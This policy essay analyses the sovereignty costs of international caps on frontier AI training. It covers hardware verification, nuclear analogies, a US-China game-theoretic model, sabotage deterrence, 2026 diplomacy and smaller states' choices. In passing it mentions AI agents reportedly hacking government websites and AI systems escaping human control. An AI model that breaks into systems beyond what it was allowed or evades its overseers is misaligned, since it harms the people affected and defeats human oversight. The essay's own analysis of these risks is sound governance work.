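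These two uses affect sovereignty differently. A processor that only reports reveals a narrow fact to others, while one that can block computations gives authority to whoever writes its rules or renews its licence. If the same chips served hospitals and banks, a dispute over one training run could also threaten ordinary services. A state would therefore need to know who could change the rules, how many parties had to agree, and what the chips would do if those parties couldn't agree.

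Governments would also worry about hidden weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest open designs that every party can examine, a new design developed jointly, or two processors from rival blocs whose outputs must match. Using two processors might raise the added cost from, say, 5% of the cost of a chip to 10%. For the enclosure, each bloc could instead build the ones that protect its rival's chips, since it would want them to be hard to break. Aarne and Petrie would not do the same with the security processor, because its maker might be able to restrict the rival's chips.

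Inspectors would have to watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand and a manufacturer had hidden 1,000 compromised devices among them, they would have a 63% chance of picking at least one. The chance would be 95% with 3,000 compromised devices and under 10% with 100. Sampling could therefore expose an attempt to equip a large secret cluster but would probably miss a few altered chips. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief may need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model.

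The idea is still mostly a design. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread fairly quickly but that high assurance would take longer. They warn that commercial security chips usually aren't built to withstand a hostile state. The parties would also have to register or retire the many AI chips that lack the device. A government negotiating now shouldn't give up other forms of verification in the hope that this one will be ready.

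### Where the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The main question in estimating how much sovereignty a state would give up is which parts of nuclear verification would carry over to AI.

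AI most resembles nuclear technology in its supply chain, which is in some respects easier to control. Belfield reports that each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Frontier training also needs large sites, and Belfield projected that by 2030 the biggest could use five gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce. Control could become harder if China builds its own supply chain or developers learn to spread training over many smaller sites.

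Governments built the first nuclear bombs, but private companies build frontier AI, which complicates the comparison. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that these companies can alter global security faster than states can write rules for them. But a company has to obey its government in a way that a state doesn't have to obey a treaty. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models to any foreign person. According to Rasser, Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting them down for everyone, and they were offline for 18 days. A government that can do this can probably enforce a training limit at home. Its companies would still bear much of the cost, and might lobby against the agreement or ask for compensation.

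A more serious difference is that AI models can be copied. A state that hands over a model's weights may keep a copy, which it can't do with enriched uranium. Limits on training can prevent some new models but can't recall those already in circulation. The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* cites this "nearly free proliferation" as one reason older control methods fit AI badly.

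AI also changes faster than treaties do. Suppose a cap of 10²⁶ operations takes effect, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. After three years, a developer could stay under the cap and build a system that would have needed eight times as much compute when the cap took effect. To keep the same limit on abilities, the parties would have to cut the cap to an eighth of its original level, which would bring many smaller data centres under inspection. An AI agreement would probably need a standing body with the power to adjust the threshold, and member states would give up more authority than under a fixed rule.

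For most governments, the largest difference between AI and nuclear technology may be civilian value. A country without nuclear power can burn gas or build dams, but AI may affect nearly every industry. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that the nuclear comparison puts too much weight on weapons and too little on prosperity. Ball makes a similar point in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* about a model with advanced hacking abilities, which he considers both a weapon and a commercial product. The objection is strongest against broad limits on chips. A cap on only the few largest training runs would not affect most existing uses, though the state would still forgo any benefits the next models might have brought.

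### When the limits should end

A state that accepts a cap will want to know what would end it. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and finds none that sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most only provide a way for a dissatisfied member to leave.

Finke imagines that the NATO countries and China have signed an agreement capping training compute, and uses four standards to judge possible conditions for raising the cap. He ranks accuracy first, meaning whether the condition tracks the danger. Second is preservation of sovereignty, or how much freedom the members keep, including a realistic way to leave. Third is verifiability, or whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met. Fourth is precedent, or whether similar terms have worked before.

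The ranking depends on the assumption that signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Finke reasons that the more they fear it, the less they will care about sovereignty. This is plausible for governments that have already agreed to a cap, but some might sign mainly to slow a rival or avoid a penalty. Those governments would probably rank sovereignty first and verifiability second, because they would not want to stay bound by a disputed judgement about safety.

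Each way of ending the limits has strengths and weaknesses. Everyone can verify a fixed date, but the danger may not have passed by then, and developers can prepare for the day the cap ends. If the largest cluster starts at the cap's size and doubles every year, after five years it could carry out a run 32 times the limit. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but members would have to accept its conclusion on a question they may disagree about. If the agreement had no end condition, each member would need the others' consent to end it.

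Finke recommends combining these. The cap would last for a fixed period while a new organisation worked out when development could safely continue. The parties would then raise the cap in steps. A state would sign before knowing the conditions for raising the cap, so it would have good reason to bargain hard over who sits in the organisation and how it votes.

A member state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members could be free to respond by the time it was ready. Among 86 international agreements in an earlier study, about 28% had shorter notice periods.

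The other members would get little warning if a state left the agreement to train beyond its cap. A state that leaves a nuclear treaty may still need years to build a weapon, but one that leaves a training cap may already have the chips, staff and electricity it needs. If it started a three-month training run on the day its notice expired, its partners would have had about seven months in all, roughly the lead over China that Finke assumes the United States has. A longer notice period would give them more time, but it would also hold every member back for longer if the threat came from outside the agreement. Limiting how many training chips each party may hold could reduce the problem, but it would restrict them more heavily while the agreement lasts.

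## Whether the United States and China gain from mutual limits on AI

The leading AI developers are American and Chinese, so a cap on frontier training would achieve little unless both countries joined. Either could prevent such a regime by refusing to join, as the Soviet Union could with the Baruch Plan. The alternative for each is a race with the other, so whether limits are worth accepting depends largely on how dangerous each government thinks that race would be.

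### A two-state example

Two states can each limit their AI development or race ahead. In this example, which uses invented numbers, each state gets 0 if both limit. If one races alone, it gains an advantage worth 10 and the other loses 10. If both race, neither gains an advantage on average, and each spends 2 on the effort. Any racing also causes an expected harm of r to each state, for example from an AI system that escapes control. A lone racer therefore gets 10 − r and its rival gets −10 − r, while each gets −r − 2 if both race.

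| A state's result | Rival limits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It limits, r = 4 | 0 | −14 |
| It races, r = 4 | 6 | −6 |
| It limits, r = 12 | 0 | −22 |
| It races, r = 12 | −2 | −14 |

At r = 4, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both then get −6, although both would have got 0 by holding back. A promise to hold back will not last unless cheating carries a penalty. If a state caught cheating loses 12, it no longer gains from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 50%. If it loses only 8, the chance must reach 75%.

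No third party could easily impose such a penalty on a superpower. Much of it would have to come from the collapse of the agreement, which would return the cheater to a race in which it loses 6 per round. Two rounds of losses would equal the penalty of 12, unless the cheater had already won the race.

At r = 12, a state does better to hold back if its rival does, because racing alone would leave it at −2. But if the rival races, the state does better by racing too. Each state therefore needs assurance that the other will hold back, and in this example it must be at least 80% sure. At r = 18, 50% is enough, so greater danger reduces the confidence each side needs.

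The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If Washington puts r at 4 and Beijing puts it at 12, Washington will race, and Beijing will race too if it knows this. Sharing evidence about accidents could therefore help make limits possible later. But a government that wants to slow its rival has a reason to exaggerate the danger, so the rival may not believe its warnings without evidence that the rival can check.

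The example also assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. That is plausible if the harm would come from a single breakthrough, but less plausible if it would come from haste and repeated accidents. If a second racer doubled the harm, a state would do better to stay out of the race whenever r was above 8, even if its rival raced.

### What both could gain

A country that leads in AI can still be harmed by its own AI accidents or its rival's. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* lists attacks on infrastructure, help with bioweapons and out-of-control AI agents among the dangers that concern both countries. It reports that agents made by the American company OpenAI had hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal. Such agents could also break into Chinese or American government portals.

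Limits could also help the leading state. A developer that slows down to make its systems safer is less likely to be overtaken if its rival slows down too. This argument depends mainly on the size of the shared danger. In the example, evenly matched states are better off with limits than with a race even when r is small, but the limits are much harder to sustain.

The two governments have a narrower interest in keeping dangerous abilities away from everyone else. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that talks could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Washington and Moscow jointly opposed the spread of nuclear weapons out of a similar interest, and did so without disarming first. The United States and China could likewise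 cooperate in this way without slowing their own frontier AI work.

The burden would probably fall more heavily on China, though. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as trying to win over other countries with open-source AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot keep them from a terrorist group. A rule against releasing the most dangerous models would reduce China's influence abroad, while the leading American companies already keep most of their best models' weights private.

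### Giving up a lead or locking in a lag

Many American officials believe that the United States is ahead in AI and that a limit would give up its lead. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as telling reporters in November 2026, "But whoever wins SI wins." SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI. Bessent has argued that American laboratories need to stay at the frontier because they provide the best defence against attacks that use Chinese models. If he is right, a cap could weaken the country's defences as well as its economy.

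A lead can be added to the example by giving one state a chance w of winning if both race. Its expected result is then 20w − 12 − r, which at even odds is −r − 2, as before. With r = 4, the leader does better by racing than under limits, which give it 0, only if its chance of winning is above 80%. At 90%, it gets 2 from the race. But once r reaches 8, even a state that is certain to win does no better by racing. Racing to protect a lead therefore makes sense only if the lead is large and the shared danger is fairly small.

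The size of the American lead is uncertain. Bessent says in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* that China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. He was defending the administration's policy, however, and a lag in making chips may not mean an equal lag in building models. Finke's proposal for a training cap assumed an overall American lead of only about seven months.

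American export controls could widen the gap. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* cites forecasts by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. If the controls stopped both and China could not replace them, it would have about 60% of the forecast compute. A training run that would take three months with the full amount would then take five. The effect would probably be smaller, because enforcement is never complete and China is building its own chips.

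These controls let the United States limit China without limiting itself, so it is better off without a mutual agreement than it would otherwise be and has less reason to seek one. It could instead offer to relax the controls to persuade China to agree. But Chinese buyers have ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, so China would probably gain little from more licences for them. Better chips would be worth more to China, but the United States could not take them back if China later left the agreement.

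Beijing has the opposite worry, that a cap would make its lag permanent. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to refuse a freeze on strategic missiles in 1964, when it was behind. Suppose r = 4 and a freeze leaves the weaker state at −3 instead of 0. If that state expects a 40% chance of winning the race, racing would give it −8, so it should accept the freeze. If it expects a 70% chance, racing would give it −2, so it should refuse. Two governments confident of winning can therefore turn down a deal, although at least one of them must be wrong.

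The terms of the cap determine which side has more reason to object. A freeze at each country's current level preserves the leader's advantage, so China would have more reason to fear it. A common ceiling set at or above the leader's level lets the other side catch up, so the United States would have more reason to fear that.

### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the major powers can restrain one another without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would have good reason to stop it, because they would be in danger whether it succeeded or lost control of the system. They could begin by spying on the project, then secretly disrupt its training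 runs, and finally attack its power supply or data centres. A state that expected this response would have little reason to try to build such a system.

The paper holds that the major powers are already in this position. It recommends that governments make the position more stable by making clear how they would escalate and by building large data centres away from cities.

In the example, sabotage works much like a penalty. Suppose that with r = 4, successful sabotage leaves a lone racer at −6 instead of 6, a loss of 12. Sabotage must then succeed at least half the time to deter racing, the same as the detection rate under the treaty. A saboteur must also find the project first. Deterrence by sabotage therefore depends on detectability as much as a treaty does, though it can rely on spies where a rival refuses inspectors.

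The threat to attack a lone racer must also be credible. Stopping the racer would raise the other state's payoff from −14 to 0, so an attack with a 50% chance of success has an expected gain of 7. If the attack also carries a 20% risk of a war that would lower that payoff by 50, the expected loss is 10 and the attack isn't worthwhile. The chance of success would have to be above about 71% to justify it.

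Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an unmistakable attack, whereas deterrence by sabotage would require a government to strike first, perhaps on disputed evidence about what a rival's computers were doing. The victim might restart its training run from a saved copy or move its next project underground. Sabotage could still work if a delay of a few months were enough to prevent a decisive lead. But it would do little about accidents while both states advanced at a similar pace, because it is aimed at a bid for dominance.

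According to the American broadcaster VOA, Wang, who co-wrote the paper and is now Meta's chief AI officer, later wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. If he is right, a government needs limits on its own projects as well as a way to stop its rival's.

Deterrence by sabotage restricts a state's freedom to race in AI much as a cap would, since a state that races can expect an attack. It also exposes the state's laboratories to foreign spies, without the managed access that a treaty could provide. The state does keep formal authority over its own decisions, because it signs nothing. The two sides could also combine the approaches by agreeing on which projects each would treat as a threat.

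### Whether it is too early for a treaty

Contributors to Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, have argued that AI treaties are premature or even harmful. There is a good case for this. Negotiators would have to choose what to limit before anyone knows which measurements track the danger, and a compute threshold can go out of date within a few years. A poor treaty might also reassure governments that ought to be worried. If cheating is hard to detect, a country with independent courts and a free press would probably have more trouble hiding violations than a closed one, so the limits would constrain it more.

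This case depends mainly on how easily cheating can be detected. In the example with r = 4, if inspectors had only a 30% chance of catching a cheat, the penalty would have to be 20. It is hard to see how either superpower could impose a penalty that large on the other short of sabotage or war.

Waiting is also risky, however. Suppose a state's payoff would be −2 if it signed a badly designed treaty now, 0 if it signed a better one in three years, and −6 if the race had by then gone too far for any deal. Waiting is better only if the chance of that last outcome is below one in three. A government that expects dangerous systems soon will be less willing to wait than one that expects them in decades. Both governments could still prepare by testing ways to verify limits and by agreeing on what to report.

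### What the governments agreed in 2026

Talks between the two governments have so far been mostly of this preparatory kind. Trump discussed AI on his visit to Beijing in May, and Fudan University (2026) credited that summit with moving the subject into more pragmatic dialogue. Roytburg reports that the two countries held a first AI dialogue shortly before Xi Jinping's summit with Trump in Washington that September.

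At the September summit, the United States and China agreed to hold further talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official texts, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The White House claimed both sides had agreed to use the new term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording.

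The governments did not explain how the channel would work. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi were due to settle details of the channel in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders.

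In a television interview the next day, Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" the same day, which gives Bessent's account some support but does not confirm the details.

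China's account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that Xi had urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems. Beijing has therefore publicly confirmed the principle of human control but not the military rule that Bessent described.

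The leaders were willing to put other matters in writing. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a joint declaration on strategic stability in Shenzhen the same day, according to *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația de a participa la summitul* (2026). In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account of the meeting. The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions than the 2024 agreement, but in a weaker form.

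Its scope is also unclear. "Any military decisions" might include a drone's choice of target, while "major military actions" might cover only the start of a large operation. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation in advance or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that by late November neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance.

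### Public positions and chip controls

Just before meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports that in September he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Yet after the meeting he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these didn't destroy trillions of dollars of value. These statements are consistent if he objects to an international body with authority over American companies but not to informal understandings between the two presidents. If so, he may accept more promises but would resist outside inspectors or judges.

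In the summer of 2026 Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. China's foreign ministry also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology. These aims may be sincere, but Beijing gives up little by stating them while Washington refuses to agree. The United States similarly sometimes proposed inspections during the Cold War that it expected the Soviet Union to reject. A country that is behind also has reason to favour rules that would slow the leader. China's willingness to open its data centres, or to hold back the weights of a dangerous model, would be better evidence of its intentions than its support for a UN role.

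The November chip controls came three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the controls violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended a pause in its own restrictions on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The dispute didn't stop the AI talks, perhaps because both governments keep the two subjects separate. Bessent said that human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition". That makes such understandings easier to reach than a cap on training, which would directly affect competition.

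Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Florida on 14–15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend, according to Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026). Neither government had announced a limit on frontier training by that date. The summit's main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies. Trade may take up much of the leaders' time because their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. Стандарт's *Преди срещата на Г-20! Кой отива при Тръмп* reports that Washington wants faster Chinese licences for rare metals and that Beijing wants relief from restrictions on chips and AI.

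### How much the two states have given up

The steps of 2026 cost very little sovereignty. None gives an outside body any authority, and none lets foreigners inspect anything.

| Step | Form | What a state forgoes | What others learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Matching official statements | Nothing | Whatever officials choose to share |
| Incident channel | Matching official statements | Silence about serious incidents, if it uses the channel | Some details of its failures |
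| Shenzhen understanding | Bessent's spoken account | Major military action by AI alone | Nothing |

The military understanding could become a greater burden later. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does. If waiting for a human to decide began to lose battles, both armed forces would want exceptions.

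Neither the United States nor China could easily catch the other violating an understanding to keep humans in control of military strikes. An outside observer can rarely tell whether an officer or a computer approved a strike, and a penalty has no effect if the chance of detection is close to zero. The understanding will therefore hold only where each government wants human control for its own reasons. That seems likely for decisions that could start a war, but less likely for shooting down incoming missiles.

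These agreements are weak evidence that either government would accept a cap on training. A state that put r at 4 would have signed them as readily as one that put it at 12, so signing them is little guide to what either government believes. Kaplow made a similar argument about the mildest nuclear agreements. It would be stronger evidence if a government used the channel to report an embarrassing incident before the press found out, or told its rival in advance about large training runs. The chip controls are better evidence of Washington's current preference, which is to slow China without slowing itself.

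Domestic politics could change these positions. The Republican Party lost the midterm elections in November, which strengthened calls in Washington for tougher measures against China. But some of Trump's opponents also want to restrain American laboratories, and the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development. In China, many foreign policy experts expect hostility to return once Trump leaves office, according to a *Foreign Affairs* article that Minval Politika summarises. They see his last two years as a chance to secure practical results that a later president might keep. That would give Beijing a reason to want the AI understandings in writing, but also to avoid concessions it couldn't take back if the next president abandoned those understandings.

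## What countries without frontier AI developers gain or lose by joining

Most countries have no laboratory that could break a cap on frontier training, so they give up little today by promising not to. Verdier's condition is that the inducement to join must cover the value of the lost option, which means these countries should join on ordinary terms. But their signatures also change little. If the United States and China restrain themselves, Portugal and Peru will be safer whether or not they sign. Such a country's decision depends mainly on what it can get in return for joining and how free it would be outside the regime.

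### AI sovereignty and dependence on suppliers

Governments increasingly say they want "AI sovereignty", meaning control over how people build, use and regulate AI within their borders. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop, finds that few hope to make everything themselves. They want to be able to pursue their own interests in a market that the United States and China dominate, which the memo suggests calling "AI agency" instead. For example, a government might contract for assured access to a foreign model while building a cheaper one in its own languages in case that access ends.

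AI sovereignty mostly concerns the control a state may lose to its suppliers, even if it joins no regime. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Other states can adopt foreign systems and risk coercion, or do without them and fall behind.

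An example of this risk came in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to shut down two models for 18 days. According to Stanford FSI, foreign governments worried less about what the models could do than about Washington having a "kill switch". The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reports that the G7, at its summit a few days later, sought a partnership with AI companies for sharing frontier models.

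The American chip rule of November 2026 reaches further into other countries. It requires an American licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese or other restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this amount at the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips a foreign data centre already owns if it later takes on such a customer.

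At the rate assumed earlier for a 2023 chip, 750 chips would take more than ten years to carry out 10²⁶ operations. The American rule therefore restricts far smaller users than the proposed training caps would. A Malaysian company that rents out chips in Malaysia may need the US government's permission to choose its customers, although Malaysia signed no agreement and had no vote on the rule.

Joining a treaty could restrict a country's freedom less than depending on a foreign AI supplier without one, but only if the treaty also restrained the supplier's government. Suppose foreign AI services are worth 10 a year to a country, and each year there is a 15% chance that the supplier's government cuts them off for the whole year. The expected loss is 1.5 a year. If joining a treaty costs 0.5 a year in tests and audits and lowers the chance of a cut-off to 5%, the total falls to 1. If the supplier's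 government remains as free as before to cut the country off, the total rises to 2, because the country bears the cost of the treaty on top of the original expected loss.

### Chip suppliers

The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make chips or the machines that produce them. If they joined an AI agreement, they would lose some sales and probably have to open factory records to whoever runs the chip registry. They are also the only states besides the United States and China whose refusal could make a chip-based regime unworkable, which gives them more bargaining power than other countries. They would benefit greatly from a vote on the control lists and a guarantee that competitors in other countries face the same limits.

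The Netherlands is already under pressure to give up sales without getting a vote on the restrictions. The US Congress is adding provisions to the annual defence bill that would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing of some chip-making machines for Chinese customers. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that the Dutch and French governments oppose this and that ASML earns only 1% of its revenue in Europe. The Dutch government should compare a treaty's limits with the ones Washington is likely to impose anyway.

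For Taiwan and South Korea, refusing to join could also strain relations with the United States, which protects them, as it did over nuclear technology in the 1970s. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, but Taiwan isn't a member of the United Nations and cannot join most treaties. An agreement negotiated at the UN would need a separate arrangement to cover Taiwan.

Stanford FSI warns that control over a scarce resource may work as a threat only once, because customers then look for other suppliers. A chip-making state would probably do better to trade this leverage for a permanent vote while the leverage lasts.

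### Large markets and data centre hosts

India, Brazil and the members of the European Union have large markets, while Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have attracted many data centres. If they joined, these states would give up some privacy over who owns and uses their chips, lose some foreign customers, and wait for new models while testers examine them. In return, they could ask for dependable chip licences, early access to models for their own testers, and a vote on the standards.

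Countries that refuse to join would still be monitored. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rule and may respond with import restrictions or by adding offenders to the Entity List, an American trade blacklist. It also reports that Malaysia will make its data centres disclose their chip imports and power use. An international registry would require much of the same information. Joining a treaty would therefore add little sovereignty cost if it replaced these American demands with common ones, but it would be harder to justify if it only added a second set of inspectors.

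### States with little compute

By joining, many countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia would give up the option to train frontier AI models, but they could not train one for years anyway. Their largest immediate loss might come from a ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models, because their companies and universities can download published weights for free and adapt them to local languages.

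Countries without frontier AI developers could ask for subsidised compute, trained testers, help in defending their networks and early warning of AI incidents. Other countries have little reason to punish them for refusing to join or, for the same reason, to offer them much. Stanford FSI doubts that these states would have any leverage over Washington unless they have data, energy or minerals it wants. It also finds that many of their governments worry more about lost jobs and unfair terms of trade than about catastrophic accidents, so a promise of safety alone would not attract them. Bargaining as a group would help, since their votes matter in the United Nations even when their markets are small.

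| Kind of state | What it would forgo | What it could be offered | What refusal could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and equipment suppliers | Sales; secrecy of factory records | A vote on control lists; equal limits on competitors | American trade pressure; weaker protection for some allies |
| Large markets and data centre hosts | Some customers; unobserved chip ownership; immediate access to new models | Chip licences; early models for testing; a vote on standards | Lost licences, import restrictions or blacklisting |
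| States with little compute | A distant option to train frontier models; perhaps new open models | Compute, testing capacity, incident warnings, a vote | Little directly, unless chip exporters sell only to members |

### The objection to a club of advanced states

Critics of control regimes have good reason to fear that an AI treaty would entrench the present inequality. NPT+, the option of keeping advanced AI within a small club, would repeat the division that led India to refuse the NPT. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry raised the same complaint about an American-led group in November 2026, opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. Beijing has its own reasons to discourage countries from joining that group, but the merit of the complaint doesn't depend on them.

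The inequality could also cost excluded countries more than it did with nuclear weapons, because a country can grow rich without a bomb. If AI let the club's members grow by 3% a year while others grew by 2%, the members' economies would grow about 22% larger relative to the rest over 20 years. A state that gave up its own programme would want a written guarantee of a share of that growth.

However, a country that stays out still faces this inequality. Compute became concentrated without a treaty, and the country still has to buy from the same few suppliers. Its best alternative may be to develop AI with other countries. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that middle-sized powers could produce competitive frontier models by pooling compute and researchers. It notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United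 States and China. That count includes people who have moved to American companies, so it overstates the available talent. The blueprint also acknowledges that keeping up with the frontier would probably take much more investment.

European governments are trying something less ambitious. In December 2026, eight large companies agreed to cooperate on AI and chips, including new computing capacity from ASML and the French developer Mistral. At the launch, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe should invest where dependence was riskiest, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

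A training cap would forbid a pooled project if it took effect before the project succeeded, and would have another frontier developer to restrain if it took effect later. Governments that want to keep the option of a pooled project could ask for a fixed-term cap, or for access to the leaders' models while the cap lasts. Without either of these, the objection seems right to me for countries that could realistically catch up, and weaker for the many that could not.

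### The San Francisco and Paris declarations

The commitments already on offer are much less demanding than a cap. One can compare them on Abbott and colleagues' scale of obligation, precision and delegation.

The San Francisco Declaration came out of Pax Silica, a group that the United States and five partners founded in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. On 15 November 2026 the United States signed it with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign later. Germany, the Netherlands and the Commission had joined Pax Silica itself in June, along with Greece, according to *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (Evertiq, 2026).

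The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), defines the "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure" that AI depends on and calls protecting them a shared endeavour. It reaffirms the importance of cooperating to enforce each country's controls. It proposes five working groups but sets up no inspectorate or penalties. It recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access" to new technologies but does not promise signatories chips.

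Within a day of the signing, the United States released a new chip rule that restricted three of the signatories. Singapore and the UAE now need licences for advanced chips, with some exceptions. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), chip designers based in Israel cannot get the "authorized" status available to designers in closer partner countries, and they face disruption unless they already have separate approval. A government should therefore not treat chip supply as a benefit of signing until it has a separate commitment.

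The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron arranged on 9 November 2026, deals with dangerous models more directly. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists its state signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten AI companies also signed, including Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, but that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but are not on the list of signatories.

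ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the agreement's terms. Developers promise to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts test their models, and build in ways to shut them down. The signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a common format and strengthen early warning of serious incidents. Governments also plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who pays for large-scale harm.

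Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with the content but that it would not work without regulators to follow up. Still, a small country gains something useful from the Paris Call and gives up very little, since it can read the published results without running its own testing institute.

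### The Council of Europe convention and the United Nations

The Council of Europe's AI convention is the only one of these texts that can legally bind states. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the first signatories included Britain, Israel, Norway, the United States and the European Union. Canada and Japan signed in early 2025. The convention comes into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, and binds only those that ratify. The United States signed under the Biden administration, and the current administration seems unlikely to seek ratification.

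Parties to the convention must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks and offer remedies to people whose rights an AI system has violated. But the convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet in use, and it lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security. Each party chooses its own overseers and reports to a conference of the parties. A state that already protects these rights would give up little by ratifying, but it would also get little protection from an accident in a foreign laboratory.

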